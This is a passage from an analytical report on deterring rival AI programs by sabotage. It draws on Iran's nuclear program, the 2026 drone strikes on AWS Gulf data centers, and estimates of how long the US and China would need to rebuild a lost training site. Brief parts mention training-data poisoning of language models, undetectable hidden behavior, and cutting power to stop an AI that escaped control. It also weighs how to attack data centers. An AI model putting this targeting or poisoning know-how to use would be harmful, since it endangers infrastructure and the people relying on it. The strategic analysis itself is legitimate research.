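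In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Institute for Science and International Security lists other places where some of it might be, including Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz, and the nearby, deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain site. Yeung (2026) reported in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* that Israel believes Iran has put uranium and advanced centrifuges inside Pickaxe. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, could neither confirm nor deny that centrifuges had been moved, according to Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show*.

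Iran is also digging a large new complex at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Work started in December 2025 and has gone unusually fast. Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* reports that the site's purpose is unclear and that nothing links it to the missing uranium. The site could be for missiles.

Expertise is harder to track than buildings or uranium. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Grossi told CBS News that month that Iran could have some cascades running again within months, and that nobody could undo what it had learned. Whether Iran has restarted any cascades is unknown, because the IAEA cannot say if enrichment has stopped or how many centrifuges the country has.

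In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China opposed. Iran offered to resume inspections only as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Two months later, Iran said full inspections would have to wait until the American military threat was gone.

Any strategy of repeated sabotage faces a serious problem, because a government needs good information to judge whether it must attack again, and its attacks give the victim a reason to hide. Under MAIM, governments would need even better information to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI work.

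### Iran's replies outside the nuclear field

Iran's first major replies were cyberattacks, though their connection to Stuxnet is uncertain. In August 2012, malicious software wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. A group that claimed responsibility cited Saudi policy in the region, but American officials suspected Iran. In a 2013 document, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, attributed the attack to Iran and noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012. The April attack seems a more likely trigger than Stuxnet. The August attack also hit a Saudi company, although the main suspects for Stuxnet were the United States and Israel.

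The evidence of retaliation is better for the attacks on American banks. From 2012 into 2013, floods of internet traffic repeatedly made bank websites slow or unavailable. The attackers said they were protesting a video that insulted Islam, but the NSA document, which The Intercept published in 2015, reported intelligence that the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear program. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who had worked for companies linked to the Iranian government.

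The next publicly known major sabotage at Natanz came in 2020. Iran and the United States began serious negotiations in 2013 and reached an agreement in 2015, which gave the saboteurs a separate reason to stop. The cyberattacks on Saudi computers and American bank websites therefore may not explain the pause.

Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American air base in the Middle East, was clearly retaliation. Iran announced it as such when it fired on 23 June 2025, a day after the American bombing, and said it had used as many missiles as the United States had used bombs. It gave advance warning, air defenses shot down nearly all the missiles, and nobody was hurt. A ceasefire followed within a day, which suggests that Iran wanted to answer the attack without provoking another, and it avoided another for eight months.

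In 2026, Iran did much more damage. It took control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry oil and gas out of the Persian Gulf, and attacked data centers in Gulf countries. In The Wire China, business professor S. Alex Yang and law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argued that Iran had disrupted the entire world economy, although its armed forces were far weaker than America's. Cheap drones forced the defenders to use missiles costing millions of dollars, and occasional, unpredictable attacks on shipping were enough to make insurers refuse coverage. Yang and Zhang thought the economic damage had pushed Trump toward a ceasefire.

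They wrote their opinion piece in April, while events were still unfolding, but the later negotiations support part of their case. By June, talks between the United States and Iran had focused on reopening the strait, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. Al-Monitor described efforts to reach a preliminary deal that would leave nuclear issues for later. Iran had therefore gained a bargaining advantage outside the field where it had been sabotaged. However, Iran put pressure on shipping in response to a whole war, which doesn't show that it would do the same if only a few nuclear facilities were bombed.

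It did not end the attacks either. The most intense fighting stopped in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site in November after what an American official called Iranian aggression against US forces. Trump had threatened in July to bomb Pickaxe Mountain. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) attributed the delay to the need for proof of nuclear activity, fresh stocks of heavy bombs and extremely precise planning. If Ben-Yishai is right, the site's depth protected it at least as much as any fear of retaliation did. Israel said in late November that it was ready to strike Iran alone.

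### Osirak and the danger of a secret rebuild

Israel had bombed a nuclear program before. On 7 June 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor France had sold to Iraq that was not yet operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate militarily. Many people considered the raid a complete success.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build nuclear weapons but had no dedicated program to build them. The attack convinced Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on it, said that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Hamza is a disputed witness, so those numbers are doubtful, but Braut-Hegghammer's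 argument doesn't depend on them.

After the raid, Iraq pursued enriched uranium at hidden sites instead of relying on a reactor that foreigners could watch. Its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War effectively ended the effort before it produced a bomb, and inspectors learned how large the effort was only afterward. The raid removed one route to a bomb but made the remaining routes harder to see. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into its bombed facilities creates the same danger, except that Iran already has a large stock of highly enriched uranium.

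### How Iran's options compare with a second strike

Iran's ability to retaliate survived every attack, and surviving attack is the first function of a second strike. Stuxnet did not affect Iran's missiles or hackers. After two bombing campaigns that hit both military and nuclear targets, Iran could still launch drones in November 2026. Geography helped, because bombing cannot change Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz. Much of the nuclear program also survived, which helped Iran recover but did not punish its attackers.

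Iran's record before 2026 is poor on the second function, cost. The attacks on Aramco and the banks were expensive nuisances, and Iran deliberately limited the damage at Al Udeid. None of them came close to outweighing what an attacker might hope to gain by delaying an Iranian bomb. Closing the strait was far more serious, but governments had known for decades that Iran might try it, and the United States and Israel went to war anyway. They may have doubted that Iran would do it, or thought the harm acceptable. A threat that an attacker discounts in advance has failed as deterrence, even if it later helps the victim end the war, as this one probably did.

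Patience, the third function, was easier for Iran while the attacks on it were covert. Two years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the attack on Aramco, and nothing forced Iran to respond sooner. After June 2025, it had to rebuild under the threat of renewed bombing. Its attackers also had less reason to be patient, since each month without inspections gave Iran more time to move uranium or build centrifuges unseen.

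Iran's case is more favorable to deterrence by denial than its quick recovery from Stuxnet suggests. As far as outsiders know, Iran still has no nuclear weapon. Sanctions, diplomacy and Iran's own choices contributed to this, but sabotage may have helped. An attacker doesn't have to destroy a program permanently if it can strike again often enough. If attacks come eight months apart, a program that loses six months each time still gains two months between attacks, but one that loses a year never catches up. After Stuxnet, Iran had years to recover, and its program grew far beyond its earlier size. It had only eight months between the two wars, and how much it rebuilt is unknown.

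But this kind of denial commits the attacker to further attacks, and Iran did not give up its program in response. A state trying to deter a rival from building superintelligence would want the rival to stop after the first warning.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Enriched uranium cannot be copied, so Iran has to guard a few hundred kilograms of it in particular places, where an enemy could seize or bury it. The owner of an AI model can keep backups, but model weights lose their value much faster. Uranium enriched in 2025 will be just as useful in ten years, while an AI model may fall behind its competitors within months. A sabotaged AI program could therefore recover every file and still end up behind its competitors.

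Centrifuges resemble AI chips in that a program has to replace them one by one. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges despite sanctions. Few countries could do the same with the most advanced chips, so an AI program might rebuild its computing power much more slowly than Iran replaced its centrifuges. It might still recover its data much faster than Iran could replace its uranium.

Iran also had no nuclear deterrent, so the United States and Israel could bomb its facilities openly without fearing a nuclear reply. They would have to be far more cautious with China or Russia. The covert attacks from Stuxnet to 2021 are therefore probably a better guide to two nuclear powers sabotaging each other's AI programs than the wars of 2025 and 2026. Between Stuxnet and 2021, Iran rebuilt what it had lost, expanded its program and replied mostly in ways it could deny.

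## The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf began on 1 March 2026, a day after the war did. Drones damaged three sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, all owned by Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware.

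Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The strikes were cross-domain retaliation, and neither side was trying to disable the other's AI program. They also provided the first real evidence of how bombing affects a large computing service.

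### What failed, and for how long

Amazon groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three physically separate availability zones. The zones in a region lie within 100 kilometers of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), so data can pass between them almost without delay. If one zone fails, the others should take over its work, a process called failover.

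IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) has copies of Amazon's status posts from the first three days. On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" struck a data center in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power, including its generators. The next morning a second UAE zone lost power, and a zone in Bahrain failed within minutes of it, according to the posts in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon confirmed that drones were responsible only after these failures.

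Bahrain came under attack again in the following weeks. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a customer's log, dates the loss of a second zone there to about 23 March. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, puts it in April. Tom's Hardware reports at least two further strikes, the last in early April. Amazon's forecasts got worse each time:

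| 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First zone loses power; Amazon expects to restore it within hours | Normal service |
| 2 March | Second zone loses power; Amazon expects repairs to take at least a day | First zone loses power; same forecast |
| Late March to April | Two zones still impaired | Whole region goes offline |
| 30 April | Amazon expects recovery to take several months | Same forecast |
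| 15 September | Amazon cannot recover data held only in the first zone; work on the other two continues | Amazon cannot recover data held only in this region; next update due in early 2027 |

Most of the capacity had not returned by the fall. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, reported more than 130 services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five in each country.

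The drones may have directly destroyed fairly little equipment. An internal Amazon document, obtained by Business Insider and cited by the Czech portal Centrum.cz, lists 14 racks of servers out of operation and five more affected in one UAE building that took a direct hit. But water from the firefighting got into the building, and the cooling failed. Repairs then had to go on during a war, while the Strait of Hormuz was closed and heavy electrical and cooling parts were slower and more expensive to ship. Iran's pressure on shipping therefore probably made its attack on the data centers more effective.

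### Why failover worked for some customers

Amazon designed its main storage service to survive the total loss of one zone, and in the UAE the service kept working normally after the first strike. It began to fail when the second zone lost power. Customers also could not start new servers anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged third zone.

This is partly a matter of spare capacity. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, each of the others has to do half the work instead of a third, so each must normally run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity. To survive the loss of two zones, each would have to run at no more than one-third. That would leave two-thirds of the equipment idle in peacetime, which few companies would pay for.

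Moving to the nearest other region didn't necessarily help. The software company Kong tried to move its Middle East service from the UAE to Bahrain, but critical Amazon services were not responding there either, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). It got a limited, read-only version running later that day. The two regions had separate buildings, power supplies and networks, but both were within reach of Iranian drones. Calculations that treat launchers as independent fail when they share a weakness like this, and adding more zones in the Gulf would not have removed it.

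Backups in distant regions did help. In its log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), MongoDB, a database company that runs on Amazon's cloud, told customers with copies in several regions to expect little or no disruption. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved to another region overnight, according to Centrum.cz. By September, Amazon said most customers had resumed operations elsewhere. Some needed permission as well as backups, because the UAE generally has strict rules about keeping data in the country, though it relaxed them for some organizations.

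Amazon's customers in Bahrain had about three weeks to move their data out. On 3 March, when only one zone was down, Amazon urged them to copy their data to other regions. By 1 April, MongoDB reported that its customers' systems there were not operational and could no longer migrate or restore backups. Anyone who had waited for repairs, which Amazon at first expected to take about a day, risked losing everything stored only in Bahrain. A government whose AI program has been bombed once would have the same reason to move its model weights abroad or to a distant site immediately, before it knows whether another attack is coming.

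### Why a training run cannot move as easily

A cloud service receives huge numbers of small, mostly separate requests. Any working server with the right data can handle any given request, so customers can spread their work over whatever capacity is available.

A training run is one calculation shared among many chips. Each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must combine their results before starting the next step. They repeat this for weeks or months. Zanon (2026) explains in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that this works best when the chips are close together. Slow connections leave chips waiting, and if some chips fail, the others usually can't continue until engineers restart the run from a checkpoint.

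The owner can copy the checkpoint abroad, but then needs a site where training can resume. Amazon had to move customers out of only two of its 39 regions. By contrast, a site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Nobody keeps that many chips idle in case of an attack. If a developer had to resume a run at a site with a fifth as many, the remaining work would take at least five times as long, unless the developer could find or buy more.

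In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller and less visible sites can do it. A state that lost its largest training site could therefore probably keep using its existing models, including any that its cyber units relied on. It would fall behind in developing new ones but might lose little of its ability to retaliate.

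### Backup power

Colgan and colleagues studied a different problem, whether American authorities could cut off electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. They concluded that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop", partly because it might not work. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid.

A foreign saboteur would face the same obstacle if it attacked the power plants that supply data centers, which is one of MAIM's options. If a site can supply its own power, such an attack may cause trouble for everyone nearby without stopping the AI program.

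Other incidents in Virginia suggest how long backup power can last. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites the state's environmental agency on a 2025 substation fire that left data centers on backup power for several days. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that a small data center with no grid connection lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel generators. Both interruptions were short, and running a large training site on backup power for months would take a steady supply of fuel and enough generators for hundreds of megawatts.

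In the UAE, firefighters had to turn off the generators along with the grid supply. Backup power protects a data center from problems at the power plant or substation, but it is of little use when the building is on fire.

### The threats against Stargate UAE

In late March, the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Help Net Security reports that Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia, along with defense contractors such as Boeing. The list also included G42, an Emirati AI company. In April, an Iranian video singled out Stargate UAE, Zanon reports. G42 is building this $30 billion data center in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate it. It is the first part of a planned campus that would eventually use 5 gigawatts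 of power.

Iran did not carry out its threat against Stargate. An executive at a state AI company claimed that construction "never stopped", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and in October G42's data center division still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. It is unclear why Iran held back. The heaviest fighting ended in April, and a half-built data center was a less useful target than a working one. Iran may also have feared the American response, but no public evidence shows that this was decisive. Iran kept attacking Amazon, and months after the first drones, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site, which Iranian state media claimed was destroyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

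The threats and the earlier strikes have affected plans more than construction. The Wall Street Journal reported that, as of September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the campus. That month, Reuters reported that the UAE was reconsidering the 5-gigawatt project because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). One possibility is to build a network of data centers around the country instead of a single campus, though Stargate itself would stay where it is. Dispersal would suit ordinary cloud services well but, for the reasons above, would be a serious disadvantage for anyone hoping to train the largest models there.

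Companies have not abandoned the Gulf, however. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." So far that looks too pessimistic, but Iran is still trying to deter investment. In October, the speaker of its parliament threatened "enforcement" against governments and investors that help AI companies involved in attacks on Iran.

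### Cheap attacks and weak punishment

"Data centers are soft targets," Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM. They are big, hard to hide and hard to protect against drones. If Iran needed 100 drones to get one through, at $50,000 each, the attack would have cost $5 million. Amazon's waiver of charges in the two regions for March alone cost an estimated $150 million, according to an Ars Technica report reposted on macaw.me. The drone figures are only assumptions, but even if they were several times too low, the attack would have cost far less than the waiver. The ratio is even more favorable to an attacker at AI sites, where each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, by the Wall Street Journal's estimate.

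A single surprise attack might be less successful than Iran's strikes. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, and defenders facing that many will miss some. Owners can also make attacks harder with jamming equipment, nets or interceptor missiles, though all of these reduce a commercial data center's profits.

The strikes were much less effective as punishment. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the charges it waived were less than 0.5% of a normal quarter's revenue. The rest of the harm fell on Amazon's customers and on two Gulf states that host American bases, and very little of it reached the governments that had decided to attack Iran. The strikes therefore failed at the second function, punishment, even though Iran had the means to repeat them many times.

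The choice of target weakens MAIM's case that inspections could spare ordinary data centers. Iran attacked Amazon because of a war that was not about AI, so inspections would not have prevented the attack. A country without an AI program can also retaliate this way, and it has no such program to lose in a counterattack.

The strikes are a poor guide to how a nuclear power would respond to a missile attack on a data center at home, because Iran was striking American property in countries without nuclear weapons and the United States was already bombing Iran. The Amazon sites also ran banking apps and business software, and no frontier training program is known to have been damaged. How long such a program would need to recover can still only be estimated, and the estimates depend mostly on how many chips survive and who will sell more.

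## Rebuilding after the loss of a country's largest training site

No country is known to have lost a frontier training site, so any estimate of recovery time has to rest on a hypothetical case. Suppose an attack destroys a country's largest AI data center halfway through a six-month training run. The run was using every chip at the site, the attack damages nothing else, and the developer wants to finish the model as soon as possible. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that a real site may divide its chips among several jobs and customers. An attack would then interrupt several smaller projects instead of one large one.

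### Recovering the files

The developer first needs a recent checkpoint that contains more than the model weights. Training software also keeps running averages for each weight, which help determine how much to adjust it at the next step, and a record of how far the run has got through the training data. Staff could use the model without this information, but they would have trouble resuming the run where it stopped. A full checkpoint commonly takes about 14 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 14 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

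Storage is no obstacle to keeping many copies of a checkpoint. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company's first large site has more than 500,000 terabytes of storage for training data and checkpoints, and 1% of that would hold about 350 checkpoints of 14 terabytes each. Distance is not much of an obstacle either, since a link that carries 100 gigabits per second could send one of these checkpoints to another site in about 19 minutes. Training data can be far larger. The same link would need about nine days to send 10,000 terabytes, so the developer should already have a second copy of the data elsewhere when the attack comes.

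The amount of lost work depends on the age of the latest checkpoint stored outside the destroyed site. Developers rarely publish how often they save checkpoints or where they keep them. If they save one every hour and send one to a distant site every day, a failed chip would erase half an hour of work on average, and the loss of the whole site would erase about half a day. Even a full day is only about 0.6% of a six-month run.

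A developer might still have good reason to keep few copies, since each one gives a spy another chance to steal the model. A company that worries more about theft than bombing may keep everything in one well-guarded building. If that building burned down, the company would lose all three months of the run, much as Amazon's customers in Bahrain lost whatever they had stored only there.

### Trusting the restored model

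A recent backup is of little use if an intruder tampered with the model or its training data before staff made the copy. Staff can confirm that a backup has not changed in storage by comparing checksums, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. But a matching checksum doesn't prove that the file was sound when they stored it.

A large training set offers less protection against poisoning than one might expect. According to Help Net Security, researchers found in 2025 that corrupting a large language model during training takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however much data the developer uses. If the number had risen in proportion to the data, the largest models would have been the hardest to corrupt. The finding doesn't show that a foreign state could get such samples into a closely guarded program, or that the damage would go unnoticed.

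The developer therefore has to go back to the last checkpoint it trusts, which may be much older than the last one it saved. If investigators can show that the tampering began after one month, the developer loses two months of work. If they can't tell when it began, the only safe course may be to start again and lose all three months.

Suspicion of tampering alone could keep a country from using its surviving models. An enemy able to destroy the country's largest data center might also have broken into its networks beforehand, and the attack may have destroyed the records that could show whether it did. Researchers have no test that can prove a model free of hidden behavior. A careful government would therefore hesitate to give a suspect model to its armed forces or let it write the code for its successors.

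### Replacing the chips in the United States

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. According to its *Data Centers*, the largest site in the United States in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, with about 1,475,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 1,019,000, and three others had between 769,000 and 818,000. Epoch's estimates of a site's electrical power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and its estimates of computing power are probably no more precise.

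Estimating Colossus 2's share of American computing power starts with the worldwide total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold chips worth 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were running. It assumes that new chips take three months to start running, so the difference of about 4 million is the last quarter's sales. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold per quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If this continued, quarterly sales reached about 10 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, and about 35 million were running worldwide that November.

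Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of that is abroad, and other American companies own additional computing power. Colossus 2 holds about 4% of the world's AI computing power, or about 6% of the computing power in the United States if the country has about 70% of the world's total.

At 10 million H100 equivalents a quarter, the world's chipmakers would need about two weeks to replace Colossus 2's chips. At the slower rate of late 2025, they would have needed five weeks. Shipments of Google's own AI chips reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, so these chips alone could replace Colossus 2's in about ten weeks.

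However, other customers have already ordered those chips and would have to wait if the government gave the damaged program priority. Installing the chips after they arrive can also take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But unsold chips that Nvidia and other manufacturers hold in stock, which Epoch's totals leave out, could shorten the wait.

Replacing the largest site is slowly getting harder. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the total computing power of new chips produced worldwide doubles every nine. If both trends continue for another year, replacing the largest site will take about two and a half weeks of world chip output, up from two.

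### Taking chips from commercial services

A developer in a hurry would use existing chips if it could, rather than wait for new ones. AI companies use many of their chips for inference, which means answering customers' requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1,743,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it had split its computing power about evenly between inference and research over the year. The inference half, about 870,000 H100 equivalents, would have replaced nearly 60% of today's Colossus 2.

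The five leading American developers together were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Assuming they all divided their computing power as OpenAI did, about 3 million of these were serving customers, twice the computing power of Colossus 2. Most of the world's AI chips were outside these five companies.

The United States therefore has more than enough chips to continue the run, but competitors are using them to serve paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so a transfer would also involve the cloud companies that own them. The companies might cooperate after an attack on the country, or the government might have to compel them. Either way, the public would notice chatbots and business software slowing down or failing.

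The chips at the new site would also have to suit the training software. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia chips, while Google and Amazon have large numbers of chips of their own design. Software written for one kind usually needs changes before it runs well on another, and making those changes for a large training run could take weeks. Abilene would be the obvious place to resume, if OpenAI gave it up. It has 1,019,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 1,475,000 at Colossus 2, so the remaining three months of work would take about 4.3 months.

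If attackers destroyed Abilene as well, the country would still have three sites with slightly more than half of Colossus 2's computing power. American capacity is more concentrated than ordinary cloud services, but a single attack would not come close to ending large-scale training.

### Rebuilding the site

Constructing new buildings takes much longer than replacing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers were clearing land for the site in February 2025. Less than eight months later, it was running about 278,000 H100 equivalents. It reached 1,112,000 after fifteen and a half months, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion, and its present size after about 21 months.

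The very large sites that Epoch tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). xAI says it was much faster, building its first large site in four months after hearing that the job would take 24, and then doubling it in 92 days. These are the company's own claims, but they suggest that a determined owner can save a lot of time.

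Power was part of the difficulty at Colossus 2. The company installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch thinks this may have been to get approval sooner. After an attack, a government could waive permits, and a surviving grid connection or turbines would give the builders a head start. But they might also have to clear wreckage and work under the threat of another attack. Amazon's Gulf sites were far from totally destroyed, yet most of their capacity was still missing after six months.

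A developer could avoid construction by taking over a building that was about to open. In June 2026, Epoch expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to grow from about 450,000 H100 equivalents to 890,000 by February 2027. Assigning such a site to the damaged program would delay Microsoft and OpenAI instead, which may be worthwhile if the government cares more about that program than the others.

### China under export controls

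The same calculation gives a very different result for China, whose known data centers are much smaller. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity. A site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has about 123,000, and ByteDance may own and use its chips, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a third site at 81,000. China may well have larger sites, since Epoch's database covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

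If China has 5% of the world's AI computing power, which is only an assumption, losing Zhangbei, its largest site, would remove about 7% of its total. That is close to the share the United States would lose with its own largest site. Ulanqab, China's second-largest site, is nearly as large as Zhangbei, so the remaining three months of training would take only about five days longer there. Moving to the second-largest site would set China back less than the United States because China's two largest sites are closer in size.

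Replacing the chips would be much harder. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, which leaves Huawei as a main supplier. Huawei has access to enough factory capacity to make its processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that produces them, will increase its most advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that supply the processor with data.

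Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these figures put Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

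World sales excluding Google's chips were about 6 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, by the estimate above. Even if Nvidia made all of them, Huawei's output, at 0.5% of Nvidia's, would be about 30,000 a quarter, and replacing Zhangbei would take all of Huawei's output for 56 weeks.

Chinese construction is faster than this figure implies. Horinger alone grew by about 40,000 H100 equivalents between May and August 2026. Epoch expects Ulanqab to grow by 265,000 by the third quarter of 2027. If the government sent those chips to the damaged program instead, they would replace Zhangbei in about 20 weeks. Some of this growth may depend on stockpiled chips or memory, which would run out. A reasonable range for China is therefore 20 to 56 weeks, compared with about two weeks of world output for the much larger American site.

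| | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site, in H100 equivalents | 1,475,000 | 130,000 | Epoch AI's estimates |
| Share of national AI computing power | About 6% | About 7% | Calculated from assumed national totals |
| Next-largest site | 1,019,000 | 123,000 | Epoch AI's estimates |
| Chip output needed to replace the site | 2 weeks of world output | 20 to 56 weeks of Chinese output | Calculated from trends and projections |
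| Construction time | 21 months for Colossus 2 | About 24 months per building at Horinger | Epoch AI's site histories |

Imports could change this quickly. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, so a shipment of 130,000 would replace Zhangbei. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. The United States licensed sales of the H200 to China. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Nvidia had shipped none by May 2026 because of conflicting American and Chinese rules about where customers could use them.

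China's recovery would depend partly on the United States, the country most likely to have carried out the sabotage. The United States could use export controls to block sales of replacement chips, which would prolong the effect of the attack without further violence. Smuggled chips would help China, but nobody outside the smuggling trade knows how many it could get quickly.

China could also take chips from commercial services. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no plans to train on them, though it might reconsider in an emergency. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the data center is due to begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, but the schedule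 depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

Chinese companies can train on domestic chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If the claim is true, China's surviving sites are large enough to train a very big model, even if not the most expensive kind American companies can now attempt.

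A Chinese program that had lost its largest site could probably find power for a new one well before it found the chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy, while the advanced economies it calls the "G7+" dominate semiconductors.

### Training across several sites

A developer that already trains across several sites would not have to move the whole run after an attack. Google might train this way across its sites in and near Omaha, which Epoch estimates had about 510,000 H100 equivalents in total in mid-2026, with about 160,000 at the largest. If one run used all these sites and the largest burned down, the remaining work would take about 45% longer. That is roughly the same slowdown as moving from Colossus 2 to Abilene, but Google wouldn't need a competitor's data center to continue.

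The cost in speed comes mostly from moving data between the sites, which have to combine their results after every step, just as the chips at a single site do. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, each site has about 2 terabytes to send. Assume that a step takes 20 seconds of computing and that the chips wait while the data travels:

- with a link of 10 terabits per second, the exchange takes 1.6 seconds, and training is 8% slower
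- with a link of 1 terabit per second, it takes 16 seconds, and training is 80% slower
- with the slower link but only one exchange every 50 steps, training is about 1.6% slower

Exchanging results less often reduces the delay, but the sites then work for a while on slightly different versions of the model. The run may need more steps to reach the same quality, which would raise the overhead above 1.6%. Developers can also reduce the delay by compressing the data or by continuing to compute while it travels.

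Published figures for actual systems are scarce. In December 2025, China activated a computing network that connects 40 cities across 1,243 miles. Introl's blog post *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* claims that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is a vendor, and its figure doesn't establish how a frontier training run would perform on the network. A 2% loss is possible for work that needs little communication, but for a large training run it should be treated as the optimistic end of the range.

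Nearby sites can fail together, as Amazon's did in the Gulf. Spreading a training run across the country reduces that risk but requires longer and more expensive links. It also means that equipment can fail in more places and more people need access to the model.

### Best and worst cases

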